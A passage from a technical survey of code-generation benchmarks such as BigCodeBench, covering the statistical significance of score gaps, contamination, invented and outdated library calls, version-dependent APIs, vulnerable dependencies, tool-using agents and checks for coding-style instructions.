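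Llama 3.3 70B surprisingly beat Claude Sonnet 4 on BigCodeBench-Hard, 47 tasks to 39, but its lead does not pass this test. Only 58 of the 148 tasks could separate any of the six models, since 14 were solved by all six and 76 by none. The failure counts from Sharifloo and colleagues imply that Llama and Claude differed on at least 18 tasks and at most 40. With 18, Llama would have solved 13 that Claude failed, and Claude 5 that Llama failed. This gives a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time. With 40, the split would be 24 to 16 and p about 0.27.

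Small differences also appear in papers on training methods. *GraphAlignCoder* (2026) reports that its method solved 363 of the 1,140 tasks, compared with 359 for a method based on reinforcement learning and 354 for ordinary training on code. A lead of four tasks can't be significant under McNemar's test, because p would be 0.125 even if the better method had solved everything the other did plus four more tasks. The nine-task lead over ordinary training would be significant only if the two methods had different results on 17 tasks or fewer, which is unlikely for separately trained models.

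On BigCodeBench-Hard, the method solved 23 tasks, 43.8 percent more than the 16 solved by the method based on reinforcement learning. This difference would be statistically significant only if the two methods had different outcomes on nine tasks or fewer. The significance test also doesn't account for how the results could change if the training were repeated with a different random seed.

### The newest published scores

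The most recent score reported by a model's developer is 60.6 percent, from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in September. The score is for the base model, before the further training that turns it into an assistant. DeepSeek used its own evaluation software and a prompt with three worked examples. An earlier report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also used three examples for three older base models.

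The broadest recent comparison of finished models is in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*, which introduced a family of coding models in March 2026. It covers 29 models, including several leading closed models from late 2025, on both the full BigCodeBench and BigCodeBench-Hard.

| Model | Source | Settings | Full | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, base | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Three examples, pass@1 | 60.6% | – |
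| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, base | *DeepSeek-V4* | Three examples, pass@1 | 59.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, base | *DeepSeek-V4* | Three examples, pass@1 | 56.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, base | *DeepSeek-V4* | Three examples, pass@1 | 63.9% | – |
| IQuest-Coder-V1-40B-Instruct | *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* | Not stated | 54.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* | Not stated | 53.3% | 35.1% |
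| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* | Not stated | 48.0% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* | Not stated | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* | Not stated | 46.8% | 29.1% |

None of these reports states whether the models received the Complete or the Instruct prompts. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026), a report on another code model, does state that it used the Complete prompts.

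Oddly, the oldest DeepSeek model, V3.2, has the highest score on BigCodeBench. It solves about 80 more tasks than V4-Flash, too large a gap to be due to chance. On HumanEval, V3.2 has the lowest score of the four, 62.8 percent, while the other three rank in the same order as on BigCodeBench, with V4.1-Flash first at 79.4 percent. DeepSeek doesn't explain the difference. It treats scores as equal only if they are within 0.3 points of each other, which is fewer than four tasks on BigCodeBench.

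Scores from different papers are hard to compare even for the same model. *Conv-to-Bench* (dos Santos, Castro and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct at 48.8 percent with Complete prompts and 40.4 percent with Instruct prompts. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) reports 46.5 percent for the model on the completion task, and IQuest's report gives 37.8 percent. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports 8.2 percent.

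The prompt version can explain a difference of eight points, but not one of forty. A score as low as 8.2 percent suggests that something went wrong when the researchers extracted or ran the programs. The ranking also changed, with the Qwen model well behind DeepSeek-Coder in that study but ahead of it in the list by dos Santos and colleagues.

The installed software also affects the score. Choi and colleagues found 26 tasks whose reference solutions failed their own tests, while *PreMaQ* (2026), a study of code quality, found 42 in its environment and removed them. A model that solved 549 of the remaining 1,098 tasks would score 50 percent, but 48.2 percent if the 42 tasks were left in and it failed them all. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a study of ways to help AI agents, withheld its comparison of models on BigCodeBench-Hard because the models had not all run in comparable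 environments. It argues that a fair comparison requires the same software versions, time limits and grader for every model.

Leading developers appear to have stopped reporting BigCodeBench for their finished models. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) collected nine coding benchmarks from the reports for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The nine include SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, where models change existing projects, and Terminal-Bench, where they work in a command line. *Beyond Passing Tests* compiled developers' own scores for models released between January 2025 and October 2026, using these three benchmarks as well as SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, but not BigCodeBench.

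*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same shift and notes that frontier developers no longer report HumanEval or MBPP either. DeepSeek still uses BigCodeBench for base models, but mainly uses agent benchmarks to present its finished model. A short task with worked examples suits a base model, which can continue a pattern before it has learned to work as an agent.

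### Whether models have seen the tasks

BigCodeBench's prompts, reference solutions and tests are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination. When it happens, a model may pass a task by recalling the solution rather than working it out.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found direct evidence of contamination in other benchmarks. The researchers gave base models a few solved examples and a new task, let them keep writing after they had answered, and checked whether they reproduced other tasks from the same benchmark. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of the HumanEval tasks with their reference solutions, including the misspelling "examble".

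When the researchers counted every recited task as wrong, ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.7 percent. The correction is deliberately harsh, since the model could probably have solved many of these easy tasks anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited only 9 percent of HumanEval, so contamination varies greatly between models.

The 20 benchmarks in that study did not include BigCodeBench. The most direct evidence for BigCodeBench comes from *LessLeak-Bench*, by Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025). They searched the training data of StarCoder, an open model whose developers published the data. Software flagged code that closely resembled benchmark tasks, and experienced programmers checked the matches. The team found none of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks, but 10.8 percent of those in APPS, a collection of programming problems. One version of StarCoder solved the leaked APPS tasks 4.9 times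 as often as the other APPS tasks.

However, StarCoder's training code came from GitHub between 2015 and 2022, before BigCodeBench existed. The result therefore suggests that the benchmark's tasks were not copied from older public code. It can't show whether newer models trained on the finished benchmark.

Some developers try to keep benchmark tasks out of their training data. *Seed-Coder* reports removing all training data that shared any sequence of ten words with BigCodeBench or several other benchmarks. This filter catches direct copies, but a paraphrased task or a solution with renamed variables can get through. Exact matching has the same weakness when researchers use it to detect contamination. For example, ERNIE recited only 6 percent of HumanEval+, which has the same problems as HumanEval but revised reference solutions.

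Scores near 50 percent on the full benchmark are evidence against widespread memorization. A model that remembered the reference solutions would pass nearly every task, including those with overspecific tests, because the reference solutions pass them. A model could still have memorized some of the tasks.

A more sensitive check is to test whether a model knows requirements that appear only in the tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports such a check of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on Terminal-Bench. One task is to write a piece of music in four-part harmony. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, which the task never mentions. While solving tasks normally, it stated possible hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

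BigCodeBench is well suited to checking whether a model has memorized the tests, because they depend on many details that the task descriptions leave out. For example, if a model isn't shown the tests for task 1137 but writes code that expects a file URL, it may well have memorized them. None of the five models that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested did this, which is weak evidence that they had not memorized that task.

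### Agreement with other rankings

Researchers sometimes defend a new benchmark by showing that it ranks models in the same order as an established one. Dos Santos and colleagues did this in May 2026 with Conv-to-Bench, which they built from real conversations between users and chatbots. A language model extracted 387 programming requests and turned them into 2,851 yes-or-no requirements. Another model judged which requirements each program met by reading the code without running it.

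The researchers compared the resulting ranking with BigCodeBench's using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here m is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. Conv-to-Bench reached 1.000 on the full benchmark in some comparisons and between 0.886 and 0.943 in the others.

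Only six models had scores on the full benchmark, so a perfect correlation is less impressive than it sounds. With six models, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1.000 to 0.943. The Instruct and Complete versions of BigCodeBench differ by one such swap. CodeQwen1.5-7B is ahead of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Instruct but two tasks behind it on Complete, so no ranking could match both versions perfectly. Conv-to-Bench's claimed advantage over a rival benchmark, 1.000 against 0.943, also amounts to a single swap.

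The six models were easy to rank because their scores ranged from 25.7 to 48.8 percent on Complete prompts. The correlations were still above 0.9 for eight models on BigCodeBench-Hard. This is good evidence that Conv-to-Bench can separate weak small models from stronger ones. It doesn't show that the two benchmarks measure the same skill. Conv-to-Bench was not designed around library calls, so the agreement may reflect general coding ability.

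Among stronger models, BigCodeBench agrees much less with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* includes scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for the same models. Across its 20 largest open models and closed models, the scores give a rank correlation of about 0.25 between Terminal-Bench and the full BigCodeBench. Adding the nine smaller models raises it to about 0.5, because most of them do poorly on both. The correlation therefore depends heavily on which models are included.

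Two models with similar scores on one benchmark can score very differently on another. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-5.1 score 48.0 and 46.8 percent on BigCodeBench, but 4.5 and 47.6 percent on Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench tasks take many steps in a command line, which evidently requires abilities that writing a ten-line function does not.

The correlation may also be low partly because BigCodeBench's scores are so close together. All 20 models score between 44.1 and 54.2 percent, each with a margin of about 3 points, so chance or faulty tasks could explain much of their order. The correlation is also uncertain because it is based on only 20 models, and its 95 percent range runs from about −0.2 to 0.6.

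## Invented, unfamiliar and outdated library calls

The libraries that BigCodeBench uses most, such as pandas and NumPy, are familiar to models from training. A good score doesn't show that a model can use other libraries, or other versions of the same ones. The model may invent a function or package. It may have to use a company's internal library, which is absent from public training data. Or it may write a call that works in one release of a library but not in the installed one.

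### Calls that do not exist

Miranda-Pena and colleagues define a library hallucination as generated code that conflicts with the facts about existing libraries. The code may import a package that doesn't exist, call a missing function, pass a parameter that the function doesn't accept, or treat an object as the wrong type. A missing bracket doesn't count because it is a Python syntax error, not a mistake about a library.

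One program in the study contained this call:

```python
CountVectorizer(stop_words="english", punctuation_pattern=r"\W")
```

The scikit-learn tool `CountVectorizer` counts the words in a text. It has parameters called `stop_words` and `token_pattern`, but none called `punctuation_pattern`. A programmer reading the code could easily miss the mistake.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers ran programs by six models on DS-1000, ODEX and BigCodeBench. They counted programs that crashed with one of four Python errors, which report a missing package, a failed import, a missing attribute or a wrong type. For the three small open-weight models, these are the shares of all programs:

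| Model | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B | 10.4% | 5.4% | 22.2% |
| Granite 3B | 10.4% | 8.9% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.7% | 6.0% | 7.6% |

For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, the study reports these types only as a share of errors, 30 to 37 percent on BigCodeBench. About a fifth of these models' programs did not run. If those are the "errors", as the figures for the small models suggest, then 6 to 8 percent of all their programs had an error of these types. The abstract gives a range of 8.1 to 40 percent "of responses", but 8.1 percent is the share of GPT-4's errors on DS-1000 that were of these types, so the abstract seems to overstate the problem.

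Even the lower figures include many programs that did not invent any library feature. In a sample of 200 BigCodeBench crashes that the researchers checked by hand, only 6 percent came from a misused or invented library feature. If that share applies to Granite, about one in a hundred of its programs crashed for this reason.

Some calls that seem invented are outdated. The study's example of an imaginary parameter is `use_line_collection` in Matplotlib's `stem` function. Matplotlib accepted this parameter for several years before removing it, so the model probably learned it from older code.

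BigCodeBench can show little about invented packages because its prompts supply the import lines. Miranda-Pena and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues in which 4 percent of the packages that GPT-4 Turbo suggested did not exist, compared with 26 percent for CodeLlama 7B. Invented packages are a security risk because an attacker who notices that models often suggest the same nonexistent package can publish malicious code under that name for people to install.

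Programmers already have static analysis tools, which look for bad calls without running the code. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two common ones, Mypy and Pyright, and a grammar they built from the libraries' documentation. These methods flagged 14 to 85 percent of library hallucinations, depending on the model and benchmark.

In the BigCodeBench sample, Mypy and Pyright together flagged 23 percent of the cases but identified the actual problem in only 10 percent. The researchers estimate that even a much better tool of this kind could catch at most 48.5 percent on BigCodeBench, compared with 77 percent on DS-1000. One reason for this limit is that Python determines types only while a program runs. For example, selecting one column of a pandas table can produce a Series, while selecting two produces a DataFrame, which supports different operations. Another reason is that no code checker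 can find a requirement missing from the prompt.

Repair was harder than detection. The researchers asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to fix the programs that had failed. For GPT-4's BigCodeBench programs, this increased the share that ran without crashing from 79.6 to 82.6 percent, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 46.0 to 47.2 percent. Giving o3-mini a report from Mypy or Pyright did not help, as the pass rate was 46.1 percent with either. Gemma's pass rate doubled from 10 to 20 percent without a report, but o3-mini is a much stronger model and may have solved tasks that Gemma couldn't.

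The grammar can also prevent errors while a model writes, by blocking any library call that doesn't match the documentation. On BigCodeBench, this reduced Gemma's rate of suspect errors from 22.2 to 18.1 percent, but the rates for Granite and Qwen rose slightly. Granite also solved fewer tasks, 12.7 percent instead of 16.0. Blocking invalid names doesn't show the model which name is correct. In the `stem` example, the restricted model used only valid parameters but still didn't produce the horizontal plot the task required.

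### Requests to web services

Many programs use a service over the internet rather than a library on the same computer. The service's web API specifies the addresses that accept requests and the data each request must contain. To create a calendar in Google Calendar, for example, a program must send a POST request, which submits data, to a particular address. The calendar's name goes in a field called `summary`, which a programmer would be unlikely to guess.

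*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) introduced WAPIIBench, which has 395 such tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. A language model wrote the tasks and the expected requests from the services' official specifications. The researchers then checked every task by hand, corrected 58, and tried to make sure each had only one right answer.

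The benchmark runs the generated JavaScript code but intercepts each request before it leaves the computer. It compares the method, address and data with those of the expected request, then checks them against the specification. This distinguishes valid but wrong requests, such as listing calendars when the program should create one, from requests with invented parts, such as an address missing from the specification.

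A program that requests an invented address can still pass a test that uses a mock like the one in the earlier price-list example. WAPIIBench's method catches such requests, but the method depends on the claim that each task has only one right answer.

GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, solved 60 percent of the tasks, and the best open-weight model, Code Llama 70B, solved 30 percent. When the researchers supplied the right method and address, leaving only the data to complete, these figures rose to 77 and 40 percent. Among open-weight models whose code ran, 14 to 39 percent of the addresses were invented. Even with the right address, 6 to 31 percent of the arguments were ones the service doesn't accept.

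Some of the lowest scores have little to do with API knowledge. The Qwen2.5-Coder models solved nothing when they had to write the whole request, because almost none of their code ran. When the prompt included the request's method and address, the two largest versions were among the better models.

The researchers had all the models work from memory, partly because specifications can be very long. Slack's is about 126,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), more than most of the tested models could read at once. The models had evidently memorized parts of the specifications for these well-known services, which they would not have done for a company's internal API.

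### Private libraries and the limits of documentation

The obvious remedy is to give the model the documentation. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps with two libraries the models were unlikely to know: ndonnx, which builds array calculations for the machine-learning format ONNX, and numba-cuda, which runs Python code on graphics processors. Both are public, but they first appeared in 2024 and have changed a great deal since, so the researchers used them as stand-ins for private libraries.

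Experienced programmers wrote 169 tasks for ndonnx and 187 for numba-cuda. The average task needs 4.6 functions from ndonnx or 6.7 from numba-cuda, and has about nine tests. In one condition the models received no documentation. In the other, the prompt contained the full specification of every function the task required and no irrelevant ones, which is better than any search system could be expected to do. These are the pass@1 scores:

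| Model | numba-cuda, no documentation | numba-cuda, exact documentation | ndonnx, no documentation | ndonnx, exact documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 13.1% | 15.9% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.6% | 18.0% | 20.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 16.0% | 25.0% | 23.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.9% | 44.2% | 28.0% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.0% | 39.0% | 27.2% | 37.9% |

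Zhang and colleagues emphasize how little the documentation helped, which is fair for numba-cuda, where every model still failed more than half the tasks. On ndonnx, scores roughly doubled for the three smallest models. The scores without documentation also don't show how well the models knew the libraries, because they solved some tasks by writing the needed functions themselves.

Two failures by DeepSeek-Coder show that a model can misuse a function even when the prompt includes the correct specification. One task was to multiply an array by a number. The specification for `ndonnx.multiply` requires at least one input to be an ndonnx array, and the prompt also described the function that converts an array to this type. The model skipped the conversion, and the program crashed. In the other failure, the model called `ndonnx.where` with only a condition, although the specification also requires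 the two values to choose between. NumPy accepts both kinds of call, so the model may have been reproducing patterns from the more popular library.

The researchers also measured which library functions the programs used. For the three smallest models, an average of 26.3 percent of the calls to ndonnx were to functions that don't exist. With the exact documentation, this fell to 1.6 percent. But the models still had to work out which functions they needed and how to combine them, and their programs used fewer than half of the functions on the required list.

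In practice, a search also has to find the right documentation. The three search methods in the study retrieved 19 to 23 percent of the required ndonnx functions and 4 to 10 percent of the required numba-cuda functions. Irrelevant documentation can also lower scores. When the researchers left the numba-cuda search on for HumanEval, which doesn't need the library, Qwen's score fell from 85.4 percent to between 53 and 59 percent. In one case, Llama wrote code for a graphics processor to check whether a dictionary's keys were in lower case.

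Zhang and colleagues address these failures by training the model on the library. The model writes thousands of practice tasks and solutions from the documentation, and the system discards those that crash, fail their tests or are rejected by a judge model. After this training, Qwen solved 35.6 percent of the numba-cuda tasks without documentation, compared with 25.0 percent for the original model with exact documentation. Training beat documentation in five of the six comparisons, and combining the two usually worked best. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from a lack of practice with the library rather than an inability to solve the tasks.

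*Learning from Execution* (2026) similarly argues that a model that rereads a library's documentation for each task doesn't build on its experience from earlier tasks. The paper proposes keeping a memory of which calls worked and which failed.

### The same call in two releases

A library can also change after a model has learned it. Suppose the shop wants a histogram of its individual sales, and its programs draw charts with seaborn, a library built on Matplotlib:

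```python
sns.histplot(table["amount"])               # right for seaborn 0.13.2
sns.distplot(table["amount"], kde=False)    # right for seaborn 0.9.0
```

In seaborn 0.9.0, the first line crashes because `histplot` did not exist yet. In 0.13.2, `histplot` is the recommended way to draw the chart, and the second line still runs but prints a warning because `distplot` is deprecated, meaning that the developers plan to remove it.

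The example comes from VersionExec, a benchmark that Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026) built from BigCodeBench for *Beyond Repository Boundaries*. In Task 66, the model has to plot how often certain values occur. In the older environment, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote `histplot` even after a search system had given it seaborn's official documentation, and the program crashed. When another system gave it code from the installed copy of seaborn, the model wrote `distplot` and passed.

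VersionExec is one of three recent benchmarks that test knowledge of library versions. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) wrote the tasks for *GitChameleon 2.0* by hand from documented changes in popular libraries. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) built *LibEvoBench* automatically from public code and library documentation.

| | GitChameleon 2.0 | LibEvoBench | VersionExec |
|---|---|---|---|
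| Size | 328 tasks | About 124,000 questions | 316 tasks |
| Libraries | 26 | PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy | 13 |
| Versions | Releases from 2014 to 2023 | 29 | One old and one newer version of each library |
| What the model writes | The rest of a function | A function name or its parameters | A whole function |
| Grading | Hidden tests run in the stated version | Comparison with the correct name or parameters | Tests run in both environments |

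Each task in GitChameleon 2.0 specifies which library version to use. Most leading models of early 2025 solved between 48 and 51 percent of the tasks. The releases were old enough that they were probably in the models' training data, so the difficulty was in choosing the call that matched the specified version. Scores on LiveCodeBench were only weakly related to scores on GitChameleon, with a rank correlation of 0.21.

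One of its tasks asks for a seaborn 0.13.0 violin plot, which shows the distribution of values as a smooth shape. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with the parameter `bw`, which this version replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. Seaborn 0.13.0 still accepts `bw` with a warning, but the benchmark's test rejects it. Rejecting it makes sense if the aim is code that will keep working after the next upgrade, but failing such a task doesn't always mean the program would crash.

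LibEvoBench can measure small differences because it has many questions, but it doesn't run any code. In its main task, the model sees part of a real program and fills in the missing library call. Adding a description of the function, with the name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, but adding the library version made no further difference. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore versions.

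Their data support a weaker conclusion for this task. About five times as many functions stayed the same in every version as changed, so knowing the version could help with only a small part of the questions. The gap between the two groups is stronger evidence. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, averaged 92.0 percent on unchanged functions and 86.4 percent on changed ones. Scores on changed functions were also lowest for the newest releases. Giving models time to reason raised the scores, but this pattern remained.

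When models answered wrongly, they mostly named a different function that exists in the right version, or one that has never existed. They rarely named a function from another version. Models confused versions more often in parameters. When they had to list all of a function's parameters from memory, about 6 to 14 percent of those they gave belonged to another version.

VersionExec allows the most direct comparison, because the same tasks run with old and newer libraries. These are the pass@1 scores for two of the three models:

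| What the prompt contains | GPT-OSS-120B, old | GPT-OSS-120B, newer | Kimi K2.5, old | Kimi K2.5, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 26.7% | 36.8% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| Also the library names and versions | 28.6% | 36.1% | 35.3% | 44.3% |
| Also retrieved documentation | 30.8% | 38.0% | 35.6% | 40.4% |
| Also code from the installed libraries | 33.0% | 39.1% | 37.7% | 46.3% |

Given only the task, both models scored about 10 points lower with the old libraries. Naming the versions helped a little in three of the four cases. Supplying code from the installed libraries helped most, perhaps because it shows which functions and parameters are available. But the system that supplied this code also had the model plan its solution first, which may account for some of the gain.

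These scores are weak evidence about performance on BigCodeBench as a whole, because Le-Anh and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in both environments and removed every task that it solved in both. This leaves tasks on which the version matters, but also tasks that GPT-5.4 failed in both environments for unrelated reasons, such as an overspecific test. Most failures in the final benchmark were failed assertions, and their number stayed between 413 and 424 whatever information the model received, so many of them probably had nothing to do with versions.

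### How a fixed environment can reward outdated code

BigCodeBench does not tell the model which library versions the grader uses, yet those versions determine which calls count as correct. Consider a task to add up the shop's sales by month:

```python
sales.resample("M")["amount"].sum()     # right for pandas 2.0.3
sales.resample("ME")["amount"].sum()    # right for pandas 2.2 and later
```

Pandas 2.2 introduced `"ME"` for "month end" and deprecated `"M"` for this purpose. VersionExec's newer environment uses pandas 2.0.3, which doesn't accept `"ME"`, so a model that has learned the current form fails where a model with older knowledge passes. As models train on more recent code, they could lose points in an environment like this without getting worse at programming.

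If a benchmark installs the newest libraries instead, its reference solutions and tests may contain calls that no longer work, which could explain why some reference solutions fail their own tests. Only prompts that state the library version, as in GitChameleon 2.0, indicate which form of a call will pass. A benchmark could accept either form, but its authors would have to maintain and run several environments.

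### Old knowledge against new instructions

Models also make mistakes when the prompt describes a change. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes that Python libraries had announced after the tested models' training data ended in 2023. Of these, 45 replaced an old function, 128 modified an existing one and 97 added a new one. The researchers asked 11 models to write a short example of each changed function. They measured the adoption rate, which is the share of programs that another model judged to make at least some use of the change, and the executable rate, which is the share of those programs that ran without an error.

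With only a short description of the change, the average adoption rate was 74.6 percent and the executable rate was 42.6 percent. Adding the full documentation raised them to 92.9 and 66.4 percent. Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the executable rate further, to about 74 percent.

The researchers describe this as a conflict between what models learned in training and what the prompt contains. Modified functions fit that description. Even with documentation, they had the lowest executable rate, 58.2 percent, perhaps because the name is familiar and only a parameter has changed. But the rate was only 63.7 percent for new functions, which have no older version for the model to have learned. Among the programs that still ignored a change under the best prompt, only 16.4 percent used the old function. Others left out the change or did something unrelated.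 Conflict with old knowledge explains some of the failures, while others look like the effect of unfamiliarity that Zhang and colleagues found.

The true success rate is probably lower than the executable rate, because an example can run without an error and still give a wrong result. On the other hand, the tested models are old and mostly small, and the strongest was GPT-4o mini.

### Vulnerable versions in correct code

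A program can also work correctly but depend on an insecure library version. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* includes a BigCodeBench task that needs `cryptography`, a Python library for encrypting data. A model wrote plausible code and specified version 41.0.3, which installs without a warning but has seven publicly listed security flaws. BigCodeBench's tests check only what the function does, so they would not detect these flaws.

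For its main experiment, the study gave ten models 1,000 tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to specify the versions of the libraries they used. Among the tasks for which a model specified versions, between 36.7 and 55.7 percent included at least one version with a known security flaw. Most of the vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical. In at least 72 percent of cases, the flaw was public before the model's training data ended, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

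The models tended to choose the same few popular releases, which came out 9 to 31 months before their training data ended. Old releases appear in more public code, and security researchers have had longer to find flaws in them. A listed flaw is not always dangerous, because a program may never use the affected part of the library. But if many people accept the same suggestion, one flaw can spread to many projects.

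The chosen versions often didn't work either. When the researchers installed them and ran the tests, only 6.5 to 48.6 percent of programs passed, depending on the model. Many of the old releases would not install, especially with recent versions of Python. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference. Supplying suitable versions from an outside source greatly reduced security flaws and installation failures.

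### Agents that search and run code

A natural objection is that these tests are artificial, since a modern AI agent can look up the documentation, check which version is installed, and run its code before submitting it. Misra and colleagues tested this on GitChameleon 2.0 by giving models one of three search tools, either alone or with a sandbox that had the right library version installed. The ranges cover the three search tools:

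| Model | No tools | Search only | Search and sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 40.0–44.1% | 51.4–55.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.1% | 44.1–46.5% | 44.4–49.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 23.9–33.5% | 33.2–50.0% |

Search alone did not help Gemini much, and GPT-4o did far worse with search than with no tools. A web search may find instructions for the wrong version, and an agent that takes many steps has more chances to make a mistake. Adding the sandbox improved the results in eight of the nine combinations. This makes sense because a call to a missing function crashes at once, and the error message usually names the function.

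Documentation worked better when the researchers supplied it from a prepared collection. GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.5 to 58.5 percent, and the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 59.4 percent. Commercial coding assistants, which could use the internet and a command line, were less consistent. Goose, an open-source assistant, reached 55.5 percent with GPT-4.1, while Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 48.8 percent, the same score the model got without tools.

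The largest gains came from showing models the error message from a visible test and letting them try again. This raised GPT-4.1 to 63.4 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 44.2 to 70.4 percent on the hidden tests. But the error message from a test written for the task can reveal more than an ordinary crash would. In the violin plot task, for instance, the message includes an instruction to use `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

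These agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current agents are much more capable. The results partly support the objection, since running code in the right environment clearly helps, but they also show that agents with access to tools don't always use them well.

Cipollone and colleagues give a reason to expect some mistakes even from better agents. An agent writes many library calls at a time and looks one up only if it notices a gap in its knowledge. If an outdated call still runs, nothing prompts the agent to check it. They did not test any agents, so how often this happens is an open question. In a sandbox with seaborn 0.9.0, a call to `histplot` would fail immediately, but code that uses `cryptography` 41.0.3 runs normally, and the agent would have to check a list of known flaws to find the problem.

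## Instructions that functional tests do not check

Besides insecure library versions, BigCodeBench's tests overlook whether a model follows some kinds of instructions. A functional test can check instructions about the result, such as returning a sorted list or raising an error when a file is missing, but it usually can't check instructions about how to write the code, such as using a particular library, keeping functions short or adding no dependency (an outside package that the program needs).

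Suppose the shop wants a list of its products with the best seller first. The program has to run on an old till where nobody can install packages, so the request includes a second instruction, to use only the modules that come with Python. A model returns this program:

```python
import pandas as pd

def best_sellers(sales):
    table = pd.DataFrame(sales, columns=["product", "amount"])
    totals = table.groupby("product")["amount"].sum()
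    return list(totals.sort_values(ascending=False).index)
```

The task has this test:

```python
def test_best_sellers():
    sales = [("tea", 10), ("coffee", 25), ("tea", 20)]
    assert best_sellers(sales) == ["tea", "coffee"]
```

Tea brings in 30 and coffee 25, so the program passes, and it would pass with other sales figures too. But it breaks the second instruction because it imports pandas. No test of the result can reveal this if the grader has pandas installed, as it must for BigCodeBench. A checker that reads the code can:

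```python
import ast, sys

def only_own_modules(code):
    for entry in ast.walk(ast.parse(code)):
        if isinstance(entry, ast.Import):
            for module in entry.names:
                if module.name.split(".")[0] not in sys.stdlib_module_names:
                    return False
    return True
```

`ast.parse` converts the program into a syntax tree, in which every import, loop and function call is a separate entry. The checker rejects statements like `import pandas` that load modules from outside Python's standard library. It would miss `from pandas import DataFrame`, because Python stores that form as a different type of entry, so a reliable version needs a rule for it too.

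### Thirty checkable instructions

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, added instructions of this kind to all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Their benchmark first appeared in October 2025. They started with the more than 800 rules in Ruff, a linter (a tool that reports violations of coding rules without running the program), and added some instructions about text outside the code. They then removed rules that overlapped or applied only to unusual programs. They also dropped rules that were too easy, meaning that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed them more than 90 percent of the time on BigCodeBench-Hard without solving fewer tasks. This left 30 instructions in five categories:

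| Category | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding style | 9 | Keep every line to at most 79 characters |
| Logic | 9 | Use at most two branches in each function |
| Documentation | 6 | Write docstrings in Google's format |
| Error handling | 4 | Use `OSError` instead of its older names |
| Libraries | 2 | Handle files with `pathlib` instead of `os` and `open` |

For 27 of the 30 instructions, the checker runs Ruff with only the relevant rule or group of rules switched on. To check the limit on branches, for example, it selects the rule `PLR0912` and sets the maximum to two. The program follows the instruction if Ruff reports no violations. The checkers for the other three instructions analyze the syntax tree or search for patterns in the text. All the checkers are deterministic.

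Claude 4 Opus chose five instructions for each task. It went through the 30 in random order and kept those that suited the task and did not conflict with earlier choices. Two of the researchers reviewed 500 of these choices and found all of them relevant and free of conflicts.

The seven leading models that Zhong and colleagues examined by category followed at least 96 percent of the error-handling and library instructions on BigCodeBench tasks, but only 52 to 81 percent of those about documentation. The researchers conclude that leading models reliably follow instructions with a clear, local sign in the code. However, a program can satisfy some of these rules by accident. The `OSError` rule checks only for the older names, so a program that handles no errors passes. Library instructions made up only 2.2 percent of those added to BigCodeBench, so SWE-IF mostly tests style and structure, not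 the choice of libraries.

### What happens as instructions are added

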